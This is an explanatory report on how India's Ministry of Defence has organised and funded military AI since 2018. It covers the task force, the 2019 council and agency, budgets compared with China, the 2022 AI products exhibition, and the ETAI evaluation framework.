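# How India's Ministry of Defence has organised and funded military AI since 2018

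## The 2018 task force and its recommendations

India's Ministry of Defence runs the country's army, navy and air force, along with many of the laboratories and companies that equip them. In February 2018 it appointed a task force to work out how these forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). A year later, on the task force's advice, the ministry ordered a ministerial council, a project agency and a five-year budget.

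Military AI includes much more than weapons that select their own targets. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a written reply to Parliament, India's Ministry of Defence gave unmanned aircraft, robotics, decision support systems and operational logistics as examples. R. Shashank Reddy, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India and a member of the task force, argued in *How AI Can Help the Indian Armed Forces* (2018) that the controversy over autonomous weapons should not obscure the non-lethal uses. The military's joint staff later cited his article when it described logistics as "arguably the lowest of the low hanging fruits".

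### The ministry and its parts

The Defence Minister (Raksha Mantri in Hindi), a politician, heads the ministry. Nirmala Sitharaman held the post in 2018. Several organisations work in parallel under the minister, and the Defence Secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, coordinates them.

The Department of Defence Production (DDP) handles manufacturing and is headed by another senior civil servant, the Secretary (Defence Production). DDP oversees the defence public sector undertakings (DPSUs), the state-owned companies that build much of India's military equipment. These include Bharat Electronics (BEL) and the aircraft maker Hindustan Aeronautics. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) does the ministry's research, and one of its laboratories, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, specialises in AI. DRDO's chairman is also a secretary in the ministry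 and reports to the minister, not to DDP.

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a chief, who also answers to the minister. Their joint staff, Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), writes joint doctrine and vets their long-term plans but does not command the services. So the people who would use military AI, the people who research it and the people who manufacture it were in separate hierarchies. DDP, which set up the task force, had authority over only the manufacturers.

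Indian officials count large sums in crores. A crore is ten million, so Rs 100 crore is one billion rupees, which was worth about 12 million US dollars in early 2023. Much of the public record on military AI consists of ministers' written replies to questions from members of the Lok Sabha (the lower house of Parliament) and the Rajya Sabha (the upper house).

### A task force under an industrialist

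DDP created the AI Task Force by an order dated 2 February 2018, according to the Indian Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). Its chairman was N. Chandrasekaran, who also chaired Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups.

Subhash Bhamre, the junior defence minister, described the task force's mandate to the Lok Sabha on 21 March 2018. It was to study how to apply AI strategically to national security and defence, review what other leading countries and other Indian government agencies were doing, identify priorities, and make recommendations. The ministry had already done some work on AI, and Bhamre listed four research projects, including VYOMA, a system for managing and summarising intelligence reports, and a project on teams of robots.

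The full terms of reference were a good deal more ambitious. The ministry set them out in a release of 21 May 2018, which 5 Dariya News reprinted as *Nirmala Sitharaman Inaugurates Workshop on AI in National Security and Defence* (2018). The members had to recommend how to make India "a significant power of AI in defence" in six fields: aviation, naval, land systems, cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. They had to cover attack, defence and ways of countering an opponent's AI, and to propose specific arrangements for AI safety. The ministry also wanted advice on working with start-ups in India and in the United States, on the funding required, and on which requests for information to issue over the next two years. (A request for information is an early step in a purchase, in which the buyer asks companies what they could supply.)

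DDP's memorandum listed 18 task force members, according to FORCE, an Indian defence magazine. They included National Cyber Security Coordinator Gulshan Rai, the head of BEL, and representatives of the three services, the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, universities and think tanks. Industrial Automation India, in *India now wants artificial intelligence-based weapon systems*, put the number at 17 and mentioned professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology and two- and three-star generals. FORCE's count is probably more accurate because it came from the memorandum. Bhamre later told Parliament that members had also come from DRDO and start-ups, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019).

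The ministry does not appear to have said publicly why it chose a businessman as chairman, but its statements that spring suggest that it wanted to work more closely with industry. In its May release, it noted that most advances in AI research came from companies and universities, and counted India's software industry among the country's advantages. Chandrasekaran came from that industry, having run Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software services company, before he took over Tata Sons in 2017. Ajay Kumar, then Secretary (Defence Production), said in an interview that NDTV published as *India Working On Unmanned Tanks, Vessels, Robotic Weaponry For Future Wars* (2018) that he wanted a "partnership model" between industry and the forces, "different from a buyer-seller proposition". Business Standard reported in *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge* that Sitharaman also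 asked the task force about "bridging with the private sector". A chairman from the software business suited that aim, but he could only advise, and the ministry's own officials and officers would have to carry out the advice.

A second Indian government task force on AI, set up by the Commerce Ministry in 2017 to study what AI could do for the economy, was working in the same months. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, it had 18 members, like the defence group, and its report came out on 21 March 2018, the same day as Bhamre's reply on the defence group. It proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Mission with Rs 1,200 crore over five years. National security was one of its ten subjects, but Reddy (2018), in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision*, found the treatment perfunctory and presumed that the group had left the matter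 to the defence task force.

The defence group met on 10 February and 28 April. In April the members discussed one technique in particular, in which software learns from a large body of data what normal behaviour looks like in a given setting, then flags departures from it for further analysis. The technique works only when someone has chosen a specific use and has data from it. The members therefore called a workshop to list possible uses. Sitharaman opened it in New Delhi on 21 May and told the participants that the forces lacked the infrastructure to support AI.

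### What the report recommended

The task force handed its final report to Sitharaman on 30 June 2018. In July 2022, Kumar, by then Defence Secretary, recalled that the group had reported within three months, according to the website of Rajnath Singh, who succeeded Sitharaman as Defence Minister in 2019. Counting from the founding order, the work took nearly five months.

When the task force submitted its report, the ministry issued a statement, which NDTV covered in *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018). The members had consulted officers of the three services and the Coast Guard, nine DPSUs and the Ordnance Factory Board, which ran the state's arms and ammunition factories. The statement gave much less detail about the report's contents. It said the report suggested making India a significant power in military AI across aviation, naval and land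 systems, and cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. It also mentioned recommendations on policy, institutions and work with start-ups.

Nearly all of this statement repeats the terms of reference, in places word for word. The ministry had listed the six fields of warfare there at least a month before the report existed, so the statement does not show whether the task force had worked out a plan for AI in fields such as nuclear or biological warfare, or whether officials had copied the list from the terms of reference. HQ IDS did have the report, but its summary also lists the six fields without detail.

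A more useful list came almost four years later. On 28 March 2022 Ajay Bhatt, by then the junior defence minister, answered a question from Sanjay Raut in the Rajya Sabha. Indian Defence Industries carried the text as *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. Bhatt gave seven "major recommendations":

- Make AI strategy part of defence strategy.
- Establish a high-level Defence AI Council (DAIC) and a Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA).
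- Develop a framework for managing data, with a data management office and a data management officer.
- Enlarge the existing data centres and set up a network of test beds, where developers can try out systems, with central support.
- Create a framework for working with industry, encourage start-ups to develop defence AI, and manage the intellectual property that results.
- Run AI courses in all defence training centres and institutes.
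- Set aside an AI budget within the yearly defence budget, with "a corpus of Rs 1,000 crores" each year for five years.

The last item is the public source for the figure of Rs 1,000 crore a year. Over five years that is Rs 5,000 crore (about $600 million at the early 2023 rate), more than four times what the Commerce Ministry's group wanted for its national mission. The figure does not appear in NDTV's account of the 2018 statement or in the 2019 order, which ordered smaller sums. There is little reason to doubt Bhatt, who was answering Parliament from the ministry's own files and had nothing obvious to gain from a figure that made the later budget look modest. But his one-line reply does not show how the task force arrived at the amount or what the money was for.

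HQ IDS's *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020) attributes a different spending target to the task force. It says the task force recommended that the headquarters of the three services might explore setting aside at least 5% of "budget", in a scaled manner, for AI applications. It does not specify which budget. The other target, Rs 1,000 crore, is 5% of Rs 20,000 crore, and India's defence budget is many times larger than that. Either the 5% applied to a narrower part of the services' spending, or the two targets were separate and the second was far larger.

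The primer is valuable mainly because it cites the report by page. It cites pages 6, 25, 35 and 68, so the report has at least 68 pages, and the joint staff had a copy. The primer cites page 6 for a definition of AI as the ability of computers to perform mental tasks that people perform with acquired skill, experience and knowledge. It cites page 68 for the advice that the services should find suitably qualified candidates and sponsor them for long courses leading to diplomas and degrees.

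The joint staff's primer cites page 35 for a list of nine focus areas. Some are predictable, such as better surveillance, quicker decisions and improved logistics. Others, including social media analysis and disaster management, are absent from Bhatt's seven points. The list also includes legal, ethical and moral safeguards for the use of AI. The terms of reference had called for specific recommendations on AI safety, which Bhatt's summary doesn't mention. The task force therefore seems to have dealt with the subject in some form, though the primer's wording may be the joint staff's own.

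The ministry does not appear to have published the report, although the Commerce Ministry put its own task force's report on a government website. The public has only the 2018 statement, a few parliamentary replies and the page references in the primer. All of these come from the ministry, so they cannot independently confirm one another. They are enough to establish that the task force recommended a council, an agency, data offices and a dedicated budget, but they omit its reasoning, any order of priority among the recommendations, and any disagreement among the members.

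### From report to order

Kumar said in May 2018 that the government would take the project forward once it received the recommendations. Later that year, according to NDTV, Bhamre told the Lok Sabha that the government was still studying the report.

Work on military AI continued in the meantime. By early January 2019, according to another of Bhamre's replies in *Defence in Parliament*, DRDO's AI laboratory had approval for a Rs 73.9 crore project to help the forces collate and analyse signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals). A further Rs 1.8 crore was for a network of infrared sensors to detect intruders. The ministry had also given the DPSUs and the ordnance factories a roadmap for developing products that use AI. These were separate tasks for individual organisations. The ministry had not yet decided on the shared arrangements that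 the task force had asked for, above all the council, the agency and the common budget.

DDP issued that decision on 8 February 2019, 223 days (just over seven months) after the delivery of the report. A figure of one year is right only for the whole process, counted from the founding order of 2 February 2018. Bhatt's 2022 reply wrongly dates the creation of the task force to March 2018, by which time the group had already held its first meeting. Lokmat Times repeated the March date in *AI roadmap for defence PSUs*.

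## The 2019 order: a council, an agency and a five-year budget

India's Ministry of Defence issued a four-page order on 8 February 2019. Because it was an executive order, it needed no vote in Parliament, and the ministry can amend or drop it without one.

The 2019 order covers the whole ministry: the three services and the Coast Guard, HQ IDS, DRDO and its laboratories, DDP, the state-owned companies and the quality inspectorates. All of them must "integrate and embed AI, in an appropriate manner, in their strategies". The order does not define "appropriate" or set a deadline. It also adopts the task force's advice on AI courses and long-term study, and encourages personnel to take internships and sabbaticals at AI companies.

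The order omits one of the task force's main recommendations. It provides for neither a data management office nor a data management officer, and leaves data sharing to the new council's guidance. In the March 2022 reply carried by Indian Defence Industries, Bhatt told Parliament that the services had since written a data policy and appointed their own data management officers.

### The Defence AI Council

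The Defence Minister chairs the DAIC. The other members are the three service chiefs, the Defence Secretary, the head of DRDO, the financial adviser for the defence services, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the officer who heads HQ IDS, and the Secretary (Defence Production), who organises the council's business as its member secretary. The order also includes "eminent representatives" of industry and academia, without naming them or fixing their number. The Chief of Defence Staff, now India's most senior officer, is not on the list because the government created that post only at the end of 2019.

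The council has seven duties:

- Make AI part of defence strategy.
- Give strategic direction to the changes that AI brings to defence.
- Guide data sharing and deal with the problems it raises.
- Guide partnerships with industry.
- Review recommendations on acquiring technology and start-ups.
- Review whether the use of AI in defence is ethical, safe and secure and protects privacy.
- Set policies, with other government institutions and industry, to deter misuse of the technology.

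The council must meet twice a year, and more often if needed. Its powers are mainly to guide and review. A separate body under the same minister, the Defence Acquisition Council, handles major arms purchases. In February 2026 it approved the purchase of 114 Rafale fighters, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that analyses legislation and budgets.

### The Defence AI Project Agency

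DAIPA has the more practical job. The Secretary (Defence Production) heads it *ex officio*, and DDP's additional secretary is member secretary. The three service headquarters send three representatives, and HQ IDS, DRDO, the DPSUs, industry and academia also have seats.

The agency must carry out the order. It must choose a preferred "technology stack", the common hardware and software on which developers build applications, and adopt standards for developing and delivering AI projects. It reviews how the ministry's organisations classify and rank possible uses of AI, and how they release money as a project reaches its milestones. It writes the policies on intellectual property and on choosing industrial partners. It must also make sure projects finish on time and within budget, review plans for rolling out successful systems to users, and check that users and developers have enough skilled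 people.

DAIPA had a lot of work for the kind of body the order describes, essentially a committee with a chairman, a secretary and members from elsewhere. The order does not mention a full-time director, permanent staff or premises. DAIPA could have used its budget to hire people, but it did not have to.

### Part-time leaders, and an agency among the manufacturers

Both bodies depend on the attention of people who already have large jobs. The Secretary (Defence Production) oversees 16 state-owned companies. One of them, Hindustan Aeronautics, was working on major projects worth Rs 222,182 crore in early 2026, according to the Standing Committee on Defence's parliamentary report *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). That is more than 2,000 times DAIPA's yearly budget. The committee also set out DDP's mandate, which includes self-reliance, exports, investment, innovation and timely delivery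 to the forces, but not persuading the forces to change how they work. A busy secretary would have had good reasons to put other things ahead of the agency, though none of this proves that any secretary neglected it.

Putting the agency under DDP made sense if the main obstacle was getting products built. DDP oversees the companies that would build many of the systems, and it runs Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a scheme that pays start-ups to develop military technology. The arrangement was less suited to solving problems among the users, because DDP cannot tell the Army how to store its data or the Navy what to buy. The minister can direct both DDP and the services, so disputes between them had to go up to the DAIC, which might not meet for six months.

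D. S. Hooda, a retired lieutenant general at the Delhi Policy Group, a think tank, called the council, the agency and the budget "reasonable steps at the Defence Ministry level" in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023). But he expected adoption to be "patchy and suboptimal" unless the military itself prepared for AI. He wrote that the services kept their data in silos and that some of it was not machine-readable. He proposed a Directorate of Artificial Intelligence within HQ IDS, with sections for policy, data and acquisition. The data section would bring information from sensors, drones and satellites into central stores, and the acquisition section would approve expensive programmes and write a faster purchasing procedure.

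By March 2022, according to Indian Defence Industries, the services already had an AI sub-committee and a joint working group as well as their data officers. But these were more committees, not the permanent office with authority over data and purchases that Hooda was asking for.

DAIPA was to set standards for AI projects and the DAIC was to sort out data sharing, but later accounts suggest that the common standards and shared data had still not arrived. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, wrote that India's defence and intelligence organisations were all building their AI "in silos", and called for common infrastructure and rules for exchanging data. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, likewise wrote that the three services had yet to achieve full integration. Neither offers much evidence. Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic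 Studies, cites no source for the remark about silos, and Joshi's argument rests partly on how little the Air Force and Navy displayed at a public AI summit. But they agree with Hooda, who knew the Army from the inside, and the ministry does not appear to have published a common technology stack or data standard that would prove them wrong.

By October 2026, HQ IDS had signed an AI agreement with the company Sarvam on behalf of all three services, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026).

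### Did the council meet?

At two meetings a year, the DAIC should have met ten times by February 2024 and about fifteen times by December 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published the date, agenda or minutes of any meeting. Four years after the order, Hooda wrote only that the council was "supposed to meet twice a year".

Secrecy might explain the missing agendas, since the council deals with military strategy, but it explains the missing dates less well. The ministry's Defence Information Technology Consultative Committee also discusses the military use of disruptive technologies, yet 5 Dariya News' *Sanjay Seth Chaired the 15th DITCC Meeting in New Delhi* (2026) made its June 2026 meeting public within the day. The DAIC may have met regularly without publicity, rarely, or never, and outsiders cannot tell which.

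### Rs 400 crore a year

Under the order, the ministry was to give DAIPA Rs 100 crore a year for five years, and each service headquarters was to earmark Rs 100 crore a year from its own budget over the same period.

| | Per year | Over five years | Where the money was to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIPA | Rs 100 crore | Rs 500 crore | Ministry allocation |
| Army, Navy and Air Force together | Rs 300 crore | Rs 1,500 crore | The services' own budgets |
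| **Total ordered** | **Rs 400 crore** | **Rs 2,000 crore** | |
| Task force's recommendation, as Bhatt reported it | Rs 1,000 crore | Rs 5,000 crore | Yearly defence budget |

The ministry ordered Rs 400 crore a year, 40% of the Rs 1,000 crore that the task force had reportedly recommended. The comparison is fair because both sums were to come out of the yearly defence budget. But the Rs 400 crore overstates the ministry's commitment, because three-quarters of it was already in the services' budgets. Under an earmark, a service might move money to AI from other work, or it might just label as AI work that it would have paid for anyway. Only DAIPA's Rs 100 crore a year could have been new money for AI, and the order does not make clear whether the ministry was to find that by cutting something else.

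The services' money was for developing specific applications. DAIPA's Rs 100 crore had to cover shared infrastructure, data cleaning and preparation, and training, along with any projects the agency took up itself.

These are small amounts for India's armed forces. The modernisation budget, which pays for new weapons and technology, was Rs 80,959 crore in 2019–20, according to PRS Legislative Research. The Rs 400 crore for AI equalled about 0.5% of that, and slightly less than 0.1% of that year's total defence budget of around Rs 431,000 crore, including pensions.

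### What happened to the money

The order gives the ministry's planned allocations, not its spending. It also let the DAIC review and "fine-tune" the sums, so the actual allocations may have been higher or lower. The best evidence that the funding continued is a parliamentary reply from August 2022, in the fourth year of the plan. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), Bhatt told the Rajya Sabha that DDP "has earmarked Rs 100 crore per year for AI projects for Armed Forces". This is presumably DAIPA's allocation, unchanged since 2019. Bhatt did not give a spending figure or mention the services' Rs 300 crore.

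There appears to be no public total for what DAIPA or the services spent on AI under the order. The total matters because unspent money cannot simply be carried over from year to year. If DAIPA was slow to start, it could have lost much of its Rs 500 crore without anyone announcing a cut. PRS Legislative Research notes that committees have repeatedly proposed a defence fund that would carry money over, but the government has replied that the constitution does not permit one.

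DDP does publish figures for other programmes. iDEX had an outlay of Rs 498.78 crore for the five years to 2025–26, almost exactly the size of DAIPA's budget. The Standing Committee on Defence's *Demands for Grants (2025-26)* (2025) lists Rs 357 crore allocated to iDEX up to 2024–25, 427 contracts with innovators, and 32 purchases worth Rs 1,568 crore from the winners. It also lists Rs 750 crore over three years for ADITI, an extension of iDEX for critical technologies. With similar figures for DAIPA, Parliament could judge whether the agency had done its job. DAIPA's totals seem unlikely to be more sensitive than those for iDEX, which also pays for military technology.

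The order gave no start date for the five years. India's financial year begins in April, so the first full year was 2019–20 and the fifth ended in March 2024. The ministry does not appear to have announced whether it renewed the allocation, replaced it or let it end, and it did not announce the closure of either body. Gowri, citing a government note of August 2025, still described the DAIC and DAIPA as the institutions that guide military AI.

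### The comparison with China

In his February 2023 paper, Hooda put India's military AI spending at about $50 million a year, or Rs 400 crore. He called it "a good initial step, but clearly inadequate", because China was spending more than 30 times as much.

The Indian figure is the sum of the order's earmarks. For China, Hooda used an estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, which he took from a news article about a 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Dividing the lower number by $50 million gives 32, while the higher one would give 54.

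CSET's researchers reviewed more than 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. From these they concluded that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. They stressed that they could estimate only a minimum.

Hooda compared money that India had promised with purchases that China had probably made. The true gap was wider than he thought if the Indian services spent less than they earmarked, and wider still if China spent well above the floor.

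A larger error, in the opposite direction, comes from leaving DRDO out of the Rs 400 crore. DRDO must follow the order but gets no money under it. It was already paying for AI from its own budget, including the signals intelligence project that Indian Defence Industries reported a month before the order. The department that funds DRDO spent Rs 20,586 crore in 2022–23, according to a ministerial reply carried in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Research and development in manufacturing sector*. The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds* reported that AI is one of DRDO's focus areas, but the ministry does not seem to publish AI's share of the budget. If that share were only 2%, India's total would double and the ratio would fall to about 16. Including the state-owned companies' own research would reduce the ratio further. Bharat Electronics alone spent Rs 1,472 crore on research and development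 of all kinds in 2024–25, its head told the Standing Committee on Defence.

China's military budget was also 3.6 times India's in 2024, by PRS Legislative Research's figures. To match CSET's lowest estimate for China in proportion to its budget, India would have needed to spend roughly Rs 3,700 crore a year on military AI. About Rs 3,300 crore of that would have had to come from outside the order, equal to a sixth of the defence research department's total spending in 2022–23. This seems unlikely, though nobody outside the ministry can rule it out. Hooda was probably right that India was spending too little to keep up with China, but "more than 30 times" is not a reliable measure of the gap.

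In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. That total is far larger than the 343 contracts of 2020, but it does not settle the number, because the study counted requests rather than contracts and included a wide range of goods, such as virtual reality and data management systems. Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping.

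## Projects, the 75 products of 2022 and the first rules, 2019–2024

The ministry published no spending total for the 2019 order, but in 2022 it told Parliament how many AI projects its companies had finished. It also launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi. These figures are the best public evidence of what the programme produced in its first years, though they don't show who was using the results.

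### Where the projects came from

By March 2022 the ministry had finalised an AI roadmap for each DPSU, listing the military AI projects the company was to develop.

Besides the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, DRDO ran two "young scientist" laboratories, one for AI and one for cognitive technologies. According to the Press Information Bureau, all of its system laboratories had also started AI technology groups to put AI features into every product. DRDO had apparently come close to that goal by February 2026, when a senior DRDO official said it was adding AI to "almost every solution" for which it had data to analyse, as Lokmat Times reported in *Cannot afford to depend on AI models coming from abroad*.

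The Army, Navy and Air Force used iDEX, in which a service describes a problem and start-ups compete to solve it. The AI problems included managing radio frequencies, detecting activity underwater, analysing satellite images and telling friend from foe. The Air Force also had a unit called UDAAN, whose development projects included software for planning air campaigns.

An iDEX project therefore starts with something a service wants. A project on a DPSU's roadmap might start that way too, or with something the company already knew how to make. The ministry's completion figures cover only the DPSU projects.

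### What the ministry counted

By 28 March 2022 the DPSUs had completed 26 of 61 projects, or 43%, according to Bhatt's reply in Indian Defence Industries. On 1 August he told the Rajya Sabha that they had completed 40 of 70, or 57%, the Press Information Bureau reported.

The companies finished 26 projects in roughly the three years after the 2019 order, then 14 more in the next four months, about five times the earlier monthly rate. The July exhibition may explain some of this increase, since companies had a reason to finish work in time to show it. The nine projects added to the list may also have been short, or nearly done by then.

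Bhatt did not define "completed" in either reply. It could mean that a company had working software, that the software had passed military trials, that a service had bought it, or that troops were using it. The first meaning is the most likely, because the ministry had identified the projects "for development". Neither reply mentions an order or a user. The 57% completion rate is therefore decent evidence that the state-owned companies were doing the work on their lists, but very little evidence that the armed forces had changed how they operated.

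### The 75 products

The ministry held the "AI in Defence" (AIDef) symposium and exhibition in New Delhi on 11 July 2022. Its press release, reprinted in DRDO's daily press digest *Newspapers Clippings* (2022), linked the launch of the 75 products to the celebrations of 75 years of Indian independence. Because the number matched the anniversary, it is not a reliable count of everything India had built. Kumar, the Defence Secretary, said that over 100 more projects were in development.

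The makers were the services, DRDO, the DPSUs, iDEX start-ups and private companies. The ministry called the products "newly-developed", but also said that they represented four years of work. Analytics India Magazine's *75 massive tools launched at AI Defence Exhibition* described them one by one, and its list breaks down as follows:

| Field | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 15 | Software that raises an alert when it detects suspicious enemy movement |
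| Intelligent monitoring | 13 | Face recognition that works despite masks and beards |
| Autonomous, unmanned and robotic systems | 10 | A ground vehicle that finds mines and marks them with spray |
| Manufacturing and maintenance | 7 | Software that predicts faults in gun fire control systems |
| Speech and language | 6 | A wearable Mandarin translator |
| Process automation | 6 | A machine that inspects and cleans the barrels of large guns |
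| AI platforms | 4 | A tool for building and deploying machine learning models |
| Perimeter security | 4 | Cameras that can tell whether a person is walking or crawling, and whether they have a gun |
| Operational data analytics | 3 | A detector of fake news on social media |
| Lethal autonomous weapon systems | 2 | A dispenser of flares and chaff for aircraft |
| Blockchain, cyber security, human behaviour, logistics, simulators | 1 each | Training software for technicians who maintain Su-30 fighters |

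Most of this work is surveillance, translation and predicting when machines will break, the non-lethal uses that Reddy had recommended in 2018. At least seven of the products were for civilians, including a system to spot wild animals on railway lines, a predictor of equipment failures on the Delhi Metro, and a sprinkler control for dusty open-cast mines. These seven may well be useful, but they are weak evidence that India's armed forces were adopting AI.

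The products were also at very different stages. According to Analytics India Magazine, a tool developed by the state-owned shipbuilder Garden Reach to find welding defects in X-rays was 90% accurate and had already replaced manual inspection. The makers of the fault predictor for gun fire control systems had also deployed it.

Other products were much less ready. The New Indian Express reported that Anuroop Iyengar's start-up, CogKnit, was making a Mandarin translator for soldiers to use at border meetings and during standoffs with Chinese troops. The device worked offline, but it weighed 600 grams and picked up voices from only five feet away. The company was trying to cut its weight to 200 grams and extend its range to at least 15 feet.

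An unmanned vehicle from the Kalyani Group, a private manufacturer, was still in trials. It could carry 500 kg and run for six hours on its battery. ThePrint, in a report also included in DRDO's digest, said it had been through two trials with infantry and armoured units. The Army would choose a vehicle to buy in large numbers only after further trials in the mountains of Ladakh and the deserts of Rajasthan. The Kalyani vehicle was competing with other designs, so it might never enter service even if it performed well.

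These cases contradict reports in the Financial Express and Outlook, both in the same digest, that some of the 75 products were already in use and the rest were "in the process" of deployment. The claim that some were in use is credible, but a vehicle that the Army had not yet chosen can't have been in the process of deployment.

### The two "lethal autonomous weapons"

The ministry listed two products at the exhibition under lethal autonomous weapon systems, but neither chooses and attacks its own targets. One protects aircraft from radar-guided missiles by releasing flares and chaff (strips that confuse radar) when its sensors detect a threat. The other helps tow an artillery gun by matching the movement of two linked parts to the vehicle's speed and turning radius.

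Two other products came closest to the usual meaning of the term. Storm, a drone listed under autonomous systems, could carry lethal payloads into buildings, although Analytics India Magazine doesn't explain whether a person decided when to use them. ThePrint reported that the Army was also considering Trishul, a remotely operated weapon station that could detect human movement, aim and fire automatically at up to 300 metres. Trishul is not in the magazine's list of the 75.

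Rajnath Singh said in a speech that India had started to use AI in remotely piloted aircraft and needed to go further "so that we can develop autonomous weapon systems". He also asked for early thought about the ethics and dangers of AI.

### Driver fatigue: from product to use

Bharat Earth Movers, a state-owned company that builds military vehicles, mining machinery and metro cars, made a driver-fatigue monitor. A camera in the cab films the driver constantly, and software checks for the onset of drowsiness while the vehicle is moving. Systems of this kind usually track the eyelids and head position, then sound an alarm. Such a monitor would be useful to an army that supplies mountain posts by road.

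Bharat Earth Movers could reasonably have called the project complete when the software recognised a drowsy driver in a test vehicle. The Army would also need to know whether it works at night and on drivers wearing goggles and winter clothing, and how often it alerts drivers who are not drowsy. A service would then have to order it, and workshops would have to fit it to trucks and maintain it.

The ministry's release doesn't mention any of these later steps. In it, the ministry presented the monitor as one of three DPSU products with both civilian and military uses and "good market potential", alongside Garden Reach's welding tool and Bharat Electronics' voice transcription software. The ministry expected the three products to bring the companies new business. By that standard, the monitor could succeed through sales to mines or bus companies even if the Army never ordered it.

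The Army showed a driver-fatigue device in February 2026, but this does not establish that the device came from Bharat Earth Movers or that the Army had bought it in quantity.

### Hooda's diagnosis

Seven months after AIDef, Hooda argued that the main difficulty was now using the technology rather than getting it. He accepted that a few simple applications might work more or less as delivered, but thought the military would have to change how it handled data, purchases and people for anything more ambitious.

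Hooda also pointed out that an AI system needs data from the place where it will operate. His example was desert data, which doesn't help an algorithm meant for high altitudes. A surveillance system trained to spot intruders in Rajasthan may therefore fail in Ladakh unless someone collects new data there. He considered the usual purchasing procedure far too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. Officers also rarely stay in one appointment for long, so those who learn to run an AI project soon move on.

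Hooda's remedy started with an AI strategy, prepared under the Chief of Defence Staff. It would set out goals, the main uses of AI and how widely to apply it, and would cover staffing, reorganisation and ethics. The new AI directorate at HQ IDS would then stop the three services from duplicating each other's programmes. Hooda also wanted to keep specialists in AI posts longer, and to use incentives and security clearances to bring in civilians.

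The plan was attractive mainly because it put the users in the lead, since none of the problems Hooda described was a shortage of products. But without command over the services, the directorate's only real leverage would have been the power to block expensive programmes, and the services might have resisted handing over that power.

By 2024 the ministry had acted most clearly on purchasing. It revised its Defence Acquisition Procedure in April of that year, and Gowri notes that the revised rules explicitly cover projects whose main deliverable is the output of an AI system. This gave the services a recognised way to buy such software. The new procedure did not solve the problem of speed, at least for hardware. In 2025 Gowri still complained that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, were outdated by the time they arrived.

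There is less evidence of the strategy and the directorate. Gowri's survey of the institutions behind Indian military AI covers the DAIC, DAIPA, DRDO's laboratories and iDEX, but not an AI directorate at HQ IDS. This is weak evidence, since the survey is short and may have missed one. It does mention a 15-year technology roadmap that HQ IDS drew up in 2025, which includes possible uses of AI. The roadmap covers part of what Hooda wanted from a strategy, but it lists future equipment and does not address short postings or scattered data.

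### The ETAI framework

Hooda had also asked for strict ethical guidelines but warned that they should not delay adoption. On 17 October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and DRDO's chairman, Samir V. Kamat, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework and guidelines. The launch came 27 months after AIDef and more than five years after the 2019 order made the DAIC responsible for reviewing the ethics and safety of military AI.

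DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group, which works mainly on cryptography, developed ETAI. The ministry's release, carried by DRDO (2024), gives five principles:

- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

The framework turns these principles into criteria for judging an AI system, and the guidelines give developers specific measures to meet them at each stage of building the system. Chauhan stressed that systems must work as intended and withstand attacks by an adversary. For a face recognition system, for instance, that would mean testing whether it identifies people correctly in bad light and whether an enemy could deliberately fool it.

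Suma Varughese, the DRDO director general responsible for computing and cyber systems, called ETAI a "risk-based assessment framework". The term normally means that systems face stricter checks if their failure would do more harm, so a weapon would need much stronger evidence than a chatbot that answers staff questions. But the release does not list risk levels or explain who assigns systems to them, so developers can't use it to work out how much testing a product needs.

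ETAI also does not oblige anyone to comply. The ministry presented it as advice, writing that it "offer[s] developers & evaluators" a structured approach. Gowri argues more broadly that India's governance of defence AI has no explicit, enforceable rules or statutory penalties and depends on organisations' internal practices.

Gowri is right about the law, but the services could enforce ETAI without an act of Parliament by writing it into their contracts and refusing to accept any system that failed the assessment. The launch announcement did not commit them to doing so. Independence is another concern, because Varughese said that DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework, and DRDO also builds many of the systems that would need assessing. By February 2026, DRDO had written a second set of guidelines, on verifying and validating AI systems, according to Lokmat Times.

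### A domestic framework at the United Nations

India soon began to cite ETAI abroad, though not always consistently. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views on military AI. In its *UNSG Submission*, India said it "is developing" the framework, which it had already launched. In September 2025 Sibi George, a senior Indian diplomat, told the Security Council that India "has developed" it (*UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, 2025). The earlier wording may have been a drafting slip, or officials may have regarded the launched version as unfinished.

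In June 2026 India held an event in Geneva to present the ETAI framework. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, suggested that the framework could inform international discussions, NDTV reported. He also said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". Human control, the principle that India stressed most in Geneva, is not one of ETAI's five principles, though the detailed criteria may cover it.

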